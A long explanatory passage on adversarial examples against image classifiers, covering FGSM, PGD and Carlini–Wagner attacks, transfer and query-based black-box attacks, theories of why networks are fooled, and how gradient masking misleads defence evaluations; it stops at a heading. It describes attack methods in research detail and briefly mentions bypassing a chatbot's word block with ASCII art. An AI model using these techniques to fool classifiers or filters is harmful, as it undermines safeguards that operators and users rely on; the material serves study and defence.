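L(x, y) is the loss when the correct class is y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The method therefore moves every value by the full budget, up or down, whichever increases the loss. For the ship classifier, this is the attack already described. For a neural network, it is an approximation because it treats the loss as linear across the whole budget.

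The panda that Leslie mentions comes from this paper. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another large image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon" with an ε of 0.007, about one step in pixel value in an ordinary image file. With a larger ε of 0.1 on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a network got 87% of the attacked images wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so a user who relied on its confidence to catch mistakes would have caught few of them.

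### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at the original image becomes a poorer guide as the attacker moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from its original back within that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. Other researchers had already used a repeated version of FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard by describing an attack as the problem of maximising L(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget. FGSM approximates the solution in one step, and PGD does so more thoroughly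 by taking several.

The attack on CIFAR-10 images changed pixel values in steps of two levels, up to a limit of eight levels from the original. Seven steps could cover 14 levels, so a value can reach the limit and still move back if the gradient changes sign. The tests used two standard models, one with much wider layers than the other.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Smaller network | Wider network |
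|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |

Against 20 steps of PGD, the wider network is right less than 10% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Someone who tested it with FGSM alone would conclude that it withstands about a third of attacks.

PGD might miss the most damaging change, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and each run climbs only one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart, but their heights were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This is good evidence for the networks they examined, but it isn't a proof. Later test suites such as AutoAttack combine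 PGD with other methods.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the worst error. Carlini and Wagner went back to the earlier question of how small a change can produce a particular error. They chose a target class t and searched for the δ that would

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ),

where g measures how far the model is from answering t. In its most effective form, g is the highest score of any other class minus the score of t, or zero if t is already ahead. If "ship" scores 5 and the target "truck" scores 2, then g is 3. Once g reaches zero, the attack has succeeded, and only the size of the change is left to reduce. (For the L2 version, Carlini and Wagner squared the norm.)

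If the constant c is too small, leaving the image unchanged gives the best score, and if c is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target class and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the whole search repeatedly, using the results to narrow down the smallest c that worked.

They also compared seven versions of g on handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had mostly used a version based on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With randomly chosen targets, it needed changes about 25% larger than the best version did. This is because its gradient is almost zero near an image that the model classifies confidently and then grows enormously on the way to the target, so no single value of c suits the whole search. The best version avoids this by using the model's raw scores, before they are rescaled to add up to one.

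For random targets on CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of the attack always succeeded, with an average change of 0.013, or about three levels. FGSM reached the target for only 51% of images, and those took a change of 0.029. But the repeated version of FGSM also succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.014, so most of the improvement under this norm came from taking many steps rather than from the new formula. The formula made more difference under the L2 norm, where reaching the easiest wrong class took a change of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier attack.

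Carlini and Wagner also say they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they liked by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level. ImageNet is the large collection with 1,000 classes on which SqueezeNet was trained. Their results support the claim for untargeted attacks, which took 0.004 on average, almost exactly one level. Reaching the least likely class took 0.01 on average, or between two and three levels, which is also too small to see but is more than flipping the lowest bit can produce.

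The attack was generally 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones under these two norms, though it took no more than a few minutes per image. For each image, it gives the distance between the original and the altered version that fooled the classifier, whereas PGD shows only whether an attack succeeded within one budget. That distance is an upper limit on the smallest change needed, since a better search might find a smaller one.

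### Attacking a model from outside

All these methods need the model's gradients. An attacker without them can often construct adversarial examples for a different model and use them on the target, because many adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues discovered this when they trained two networks on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A minimal change only just crosses one model's boundary, so it may not reach another model's boundary that is slightly further away.

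A transferred attack can be nearly as damaging as a direct one. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD on their smaller standard network and tested the resulting images on the separately trained wider one. The wider network's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 10.9%, compared with 4.1% under a direct attack with the same number of steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one model tends to cause errors in another. In the ship example, suppose a second classifier's weights have the same sign as the first one's for 80% of the inputs. The changes to those inputs push its score down and the rest push it up, for a net fall of 0.58, which is enough to turn a score of 0.5 negative. If the signs agreed only half the time, as they would by chance, the net effect would be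 zero.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples transfer between models because the models behave in similar, linear ways. The test gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear model both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a model designed to respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The paper acknowledges that similar linear behaviour explains only part of the transfer.

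Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) constructed them for a linear classifier of handwritten digits and gave them to a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The tree misclassified 87% of them. A deep network was the most resistant of their models, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on which model the examples were made for. Some of that spread probably reflects the size of the changes to the images, which were much smaller in the examples made for the decision tree than in the others.

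An attacker can improve the odds by making the substitute resemble the target. Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers, hosted by Amazon and Google, and trained a simple linear model to imitate their answers. Adversarial examples for the imitation fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an attacker who trains a substitute independently relies partly on luck, while one who imitates the target can raise the success rate with more effort. An attacker who cannot send queries can look for a change that fools several substitutes at once, because such a change is more likely to fool another model too.

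These rates may not be typical. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Papernot and colleagues compared different kinds of model using simple images of digits and perturbations of up to around a quarter of the full pixel range, which makes transfer easier than at 8/255.

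Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs using the target's own outputs instead of a substitute model. If the scores are visible, the attacker can make small changes to an input, see how the scores move, and estimate the gradient from the differences. Testing each value of a CIFAR-10 image separately would take more than 3,000 queries per estimate, so practical methods use fewer, for example by changing many values at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, also describes genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate changes, keep the most promising ones and combine them.

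Hiding the scores makes the search harder but does not prevent it. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model misclassifies and move gradually towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. NIST reports that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A universal perturbation is a single small change, computed from a sample of images, that causes errors when added to most other images as well. An attacker could prepare one in advance and add it to images as they arrive, without a new search for each input. NIST notes that universal perturbations also work across network architectures, which suggests that these networks have similar boundaries between classes.

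### What a norm leaves out

A norm measures how much the pixel values change, which is only a rough guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white. That is an L∞ change of 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, but a person would see the same photograph. Rotating an image by a few degrees has a similar effect. A classifier could therefore withstand every change within the budget and still misclassify a slightly rotated image.

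Patches also fall outside the budget, in their case because the attacker replaces one small area of the image with any pattern and leaves the rest alone. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but its values can change by the full range. People can clearly see the patch and still recognise the ship behind it. The threat model for this attack needs to limit the area of the change instead of its strength.

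The norm can also allow changes that alter what a picture appears to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered within the 8/255 budget. They estimated that about 10% of the images no longer fitted their original labels, so a classifier that gave those images a new label was arguably right. The study was small, and it used attacks on an unusually robust network, which tend to mislead people too. Even so, the result means that 100% robust accuracy at this budget is not a sensible target.

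Some inputs that fool classifiers have no original. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes images that are unrecognisable to people but that networks label with high confidence. An evolutionary search produced such images for 231 of 1,000 classes, each with an average confidence of at least 90% across three networks. No perturbation budget applies to these images because there is no correctly classified image from which to measure the change.

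The definition fits text and software worst. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but cannot change a word by a small amount, and replacing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The change has to preserve what the text means to a reader, which no simple norm measures. The change can also be very large. NIST describes an attack that got past a chatbot's block on a word in plain English by drawing the word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

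Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Many detectors first reduce a file to a list of measurements, and an attacker who follows only the gradient may arrive at a list that no working program could have. NIST cites several methods that build such constraints into the search, including one that produced working Android malware. These constraints rule out many changes that would be possible in an image, but the attacker also gains some freedom, because nobody checks a program's bytes by eye for slight changes.

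## Why are classifiers so easily fooled?

Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. The main explanations are that networks add up many small effects, that the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions makes errors easy to find, that networks have too little training data, and that they classify images using patterns people don't notice. These explanations are mostly compatible because they account for different parts of the problem, but they suggest different defences.

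### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are easily fooled because they are so close to linear that thousands of tiny changes to an input add up, as in the example of the ships and trucks. Engineers build them this way because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with scores that changed unpredictably between one input and the next.

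To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 progressively further in the direction given by FGSM. The class scores changed along almost straight lines, and the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. An ensemble of twelve networks still got 91.1% of attacked digits wrong, although averaging should have removed most of the errors if they were quirks of one network. A less linear model, whose units respond only near particular points, got 55.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes.

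The strictest version of this explanation, that networks are linear over the whole perturbation budget, is false. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every piece along a line between two images. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A looser version, that networks are roughly linear, could still be true, because a path can cross many pieces with similar slopes. The attacks on CIFAR-10 fit this version, since FGSM, which takes a single straight step, did more than two-thirds as much damage as PGD.

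*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step can flip the answer of a network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained, so its vulnerability cannot come from bad data or bad training.

### The geometry of many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and found no errors. They then used PGD to search for errors, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true class could not change. The errors they found were on average only 0.18 from random points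 on the inner sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.4 apart.

They also proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest from everything else is a cap, like the ice around a pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface stays near the pole. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, so a cap of that size has to reach nearly that far, which brings it close to almost every point.

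With n = 500, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million allows about 0.23. A developer would therefore have to cut the error rate by a factor of 100,000 to move the errors a little over twice as far away.

The theorem does not explain why a classifier makes errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that separated the spheres perfectly with unlimited data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to other kinds of data, but the argument still requires each class to take up enough of the space.

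Real images may not meet that condition. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry would therefore have allowed a classifier to be far more robust than this network and about as accurate. Geometry also doesn't explain why attackers can find errors so easily, often with one gradient step.

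### Too little data

A classifier may also be vulnerable because it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require far more data than accuracy, whatever the learning algorithm. In their model, the two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite sides of zero. At the noise level they chose, one labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error. A classifier that resists L∞ perturbations of size up to ε needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d.

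For example, suppose each input has 10,000 values, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of typical size 5. A linear classifier that uses a single example as its weights is almost always right, because a new input's score averages 10,000 in the correct direction and typically varies by about 2,600. Its weights are mostly noise, but this does little harm on ordinary inputs because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input, and their combined effects largely cancel. An attacker who changes every value by 0.5 can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up, moving the score by about 20,000. If the classifier averages 25 examples instead, the noise in its weights shrinks to a fifth, and the same attack moves the score by only about 5,800.

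Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They trained one on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and it learned to classify almost all of its training images correctly even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time when they were unaltered, but only 47% of the time when they were attacked. Its robustness did not carry over well to new images, although this result doesn't show how many more training images it would have needed.

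The gap was small on handwritten digits. Schmidt and colleagues explain this with a second model, in which every value is either 1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two removes small changes, so the model needs no extra data to resist them. Digits are nearly black and white, so success on them is weak evidence of success on colour photographs.

### Patterns that people do not see

The explanations so far treat adversarial examples as mistakes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them exploit something the classifier has learned correctly. A feature, in their terms, is any number f(x) computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. If the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1, and f averages zero, the feature is useful when

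E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows. A non-robust feature predicts the class of ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse it with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier has no reason to prefer a dog's ears to a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

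To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They altered each training image slightly, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make this classifier give it the next class on a fixed list. Birds became "cats" and cats became "deer".
3. They replaced each image's label with the new class, so that to a person every image looked mislabelled.
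4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In another version, they chose each target class at random. They also repeated both versions on photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
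| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. The new classifier had never seen a cat labelled "cat", only birds labelled "cat" and cats labelled "deer", yet it was right 43.7% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned what people see in the pictures, it would have called ordinary cats "deer" and got almost everything wrong. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

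Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they built a new image that produced nearly the same internal response in an adversarially trained classifier. They started each new image from an unrelated picture, so that any pattern this classifier ignored would no longer match the label. An ordinary classifier trained on the new images got 85.4% of unaltered test images right, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the data made the classifier much more robust, though still well short of the adversarially trained one, which scored 82.5% under the same attack.

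This explanation also accounts for transfer. Two models trained on the same kind of data probably learn the same faint patterns, so an attack that alters those patterns can fool both. In line with this, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled images.

### The replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the experiment with the mislabelled images.

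Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. With random target classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from leakage. With the fixed list, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so leakage cannot explain the earlier result with that list.

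In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that the alterations weren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered images classified 49.7% of ordinary images correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the first network has learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", the second can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. They say that features pass from one model to another in this way, as they had claimed.

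The most important reply was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He designed an attack that pushes an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping the correct class for ten others. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the new classifier got just 2.5% of ordinary images right. So attacks can also exploit flaws peculiar to one network, and training another network on the resulting images does not help it classify real ones. This also counts against Wallace's account, because the first network's answers determined the labels here too, yet the new classifier learned almost nothing useful from them.

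Nakkiran then built a problem, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, in which no faint pattern is useful. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. He gave 10% of the training images the wrong label and trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of them. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

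Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such flaws. They claimed only that fixing them would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than it supports the original paper's title.

The non-robust features explanation is also compatible with a shortage of data. A classifier that has to ignore faint patterns gets less information from each image, so it needs more images. Linearity explains why an attacker can so easily reverse many faint patterns at once.

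### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%, including images that no camera would take. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave "cat" a probability of 90%. The results usually still looked like noise.

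They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across. Their main measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one independent direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

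Larger images gave similar results. An ordinary ImageNet network had a ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, filled at least 135,000 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and about as many for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If "cat" fills nearly all of image space, then every picture of a truck is close to something the network calls a cat. They illustrate this with a simple model in which a class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

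(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. Two random images differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 per dimension. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, it can't come any closer to the image, so all of that distance remains. In the other d directions it extends towards the image, and the remaining distance shrinks or disappears. For D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one that fills the space.

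This model shows the direction of the effect, but not that it is strong enough to explain why classifiers are so easily fooled. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit for an attacker, covers a squared distance of only 3, which falls well short of even the largest ellipsoid. Real networks are more vulnerable than the model suggests, since the measured distance for the least robust ones was close to zero.

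The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, the more robust networks had classes with fewer dimensions, and those classes lay further from random noise. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In one of them, the classes with the fewest dimensions produced samples that people could recognise: a deer at 80 dimensions, a dog at 133 and a horse at 140.

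This correlation does not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. Nobody had trained the networks to reduce their dimensions, and the networks differed in training methods, data and design. Adversarial training might reduce both dimension and vulnerability without either causing the other. Vulnerability could also cause high dimension. Random noise varies in every direction, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples stay spread across nearly all 3,072 dimensions. A robust network needs larger changes, which can pull the samples together. To some extent, then, the participation ratio is another measure of how easily a network's classification changes.

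The 90% threshold also picks out a more extreme set of images for a robust network than for an ordinary one. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident in their correct answers on CIFAR-10, while robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident. A better test would be to reduce the number of dimensions directly, without training on attacked images, and see whether robustness improves.

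One of the networks also fits the theory poorly. It had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its frog class still had 3,016 dimensions, almost as many as in a network with no robustness. A network can evidently become much more robust before some of its classes shrink noticeably.

### Do robust models see more as people do?

The recognisable deer and dogs suggest that a robust network may classify images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They used an image generator to produce the images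 so that they contained object-like shapes instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. On the images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier predicted a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

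The design of the experiment partly explains this result. On every image, a person had to agree with exactly one of the two classifiers, so agreement across the four classifiers was bound to average 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

The results for classifiers that played no part in making the images are more informative. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust models among the 17 did not agree significantly more with people.

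All 21 classifiers were robust, so the experiment can't show whether robust models are closer to people than ordinary ones. Earlier research suggests they are. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that used small images designed to get different answers from a robust model and an ordinary one. People's answers tended to match the robust model's. In other studies, images altered to change a robust network's response also changed what people saw.

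These findings are compatible because adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same for images very close to its training images. It does not directly constrain the network's answers on more unusual images. A robust model may therefore be sensitive to some of the same things as people and still place the boundary between lions and race cars elsewhere.

### What each explanation predicts about a cure

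If linearity is the main cause, less linear networks should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several designs, but those non-linear enough to resist attacks could not even learn their training data well. Better training methods might overcome this.

If geometry is the main cause, developers have to reduce ordinary errors by an enormous factor to make classifiers modestly more robust. The results on digits suggest that robustness on real images can be improved more easily than that. If the main limit is too little data, the same training methods should produce more robust classifiers with more images.

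Where non-robust features are the cause, neither a better design nor higher ordinary accuracy will be enough, since a classifier that uses every available clue will also use the fragile ones. Developers would have to change its training or its data to prevent this, and would probably lose some accuracy on ordinary images. Where the cause is a flaw of the kind Nakkiran found, cleaner labels and less memorisation should help without that loss of accuracy.

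Salvatore and colleagues predict that no method will succeed unless it shrinks each class to nearly the dimensions of real photographs. A highly robust network whose classes still filled most of image space would cast serious doubt on their theory.

None of these fixes would guarantee that a classifier classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. Such models may agree with people more often, but they are not automatically robust. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an early generative model of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, the model misclassified 97.5% of the digits.

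## How can one tell whether a defence works?

Researchers test a defence by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because the search may have missed an altered image within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. For example, the wider standard network that Mądry and colleagues tested withstood about a third of FGSM attacks but almost no PGD attacks, so FGSM had missed errors that PGD found.

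### Why a failed attack proves little

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, because an attack can miss adversarial inputs that exist. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack then fools it on 400 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. If adversarial versions of 300 of the remaining 500 images also exist, but the attack didn't find them, the classifier's true robust accuracy is 20%.

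Nobody can test a defence against every possible altered image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 different levels, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of a single photograph. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this gives the attacker an advantage, because a defender has to show that no method of attack can work and an attacker has to find only one that does.

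Testers can measure a classifier's robustness more accurately by running several attacks and counting an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 10%. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image instead of reporting only the attack that does best on average.

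### Gradient masking

Running more attacks doesn't help much if they all fail for the same reason. For example, a defence may have gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier robust.

A developer could make a classifier appear robust to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, by multiplying every class score by 100. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a picture of a ship a score of 5 for "ship" and 3 for "truck", or 88% confidence in "ship". After the multiplication, the scores are 500 and 300, and the confidence in "truck" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual training loss and its gradient are then zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the multiplication doesn't change which class scores highest for any image, so every adversarial example that worked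 before still works.

Defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, had much the same effect. They trained one network with its scores divided by a constant of up to 100, then trained a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities under the same division. Removing the division before they used the second network left its scores far larger than usual. In their tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the defence with their own method, which works on the raw scores, and succeeded every time. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test defences, traces the field's arms race to this result.

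Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. For example, a defence that rounds pixel values ignores a tiny change until the value crosses a rounding point, when the output suddenly jumps.
- **Stochastic gradients** differ from run to run because the defence adds randomness.
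- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control, usually because the defence puts the image through many rounds of computation.

Defences that obscure a classifier's gradient make adversarial examples harder to calculate, but don't remove them. For each type of these defences, Athalye and colleagues found a way to recover a usable gradient, such as averaging over many runs of a randomised defence.

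Designers can also mask gradients by accident. Talluri reports that even TRADES, an established version of adversarial training, does so under some training settings.

Testers can look for five warning signs, none of which should appear if the attack is working properly:

- FGSM beats PGD. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, so PGD has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. Someone who knows the model can always ignore that knowledge, so it should never be a handicap.
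- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails. It could turn every picture into the same grey, which no classifier can label correctly.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses. Random changes are normally far weaker than chosen ones.
- A much larger budget does not help the attacker, even though it permits many more changes.

A weak defence may show none of these signs, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not catch every case.

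### Adaptive attacks and the record since 2018

A more demanding test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Athalye and colleagues require the defence's designers to specify it completely beforehand, and let the attacker do anything the threat model allows. If the designers then patch the defence, someone has to attack the new version. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time because, in their view, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second.

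Real attackers may know less than this. Athalye and colleagues accept that designers can keep some details secret, but think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker send queries and know the architecture and training method.

Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. The table gives the results for the defences with comparable claims.

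| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, as claimed | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: recodes each colour value as a row of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as compressing the image or rebuilding it from patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
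| PixelDefend: moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers' own published results for thermometer encoding contained a warning sign. Their white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced it to 67%. In the re-test, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy, more than it did with the encoding added, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker. Athalye and colleagues explain that the designers had trained the classifier against a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one.

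The designers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack that accounted for many more random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out and fooled the classifier on every image, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

The count of seven defeated defences slightly overstates the failures. One of the seven papers proposed a way of detecting adversarial examples that was not intended as a defence. Another of the seven, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack. The two papers whose claims survived both used adversarial training, and one of them had claimed only 16% accuracy against perturbations limited to about half the usual size.

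Adaptive attacks soon became the accepted standard, but designers often carried them out badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which the designers had tried to test adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result doesn't measure what share of all defences would fail. The ICLR study is better evidence of that share because it covered every paper of its kind at one conference.

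Designers are also poorly placed to test their own defences. They have usually spent months trying to make the defence succeed, and they may be unable to publish it if they find an attack that breaks it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

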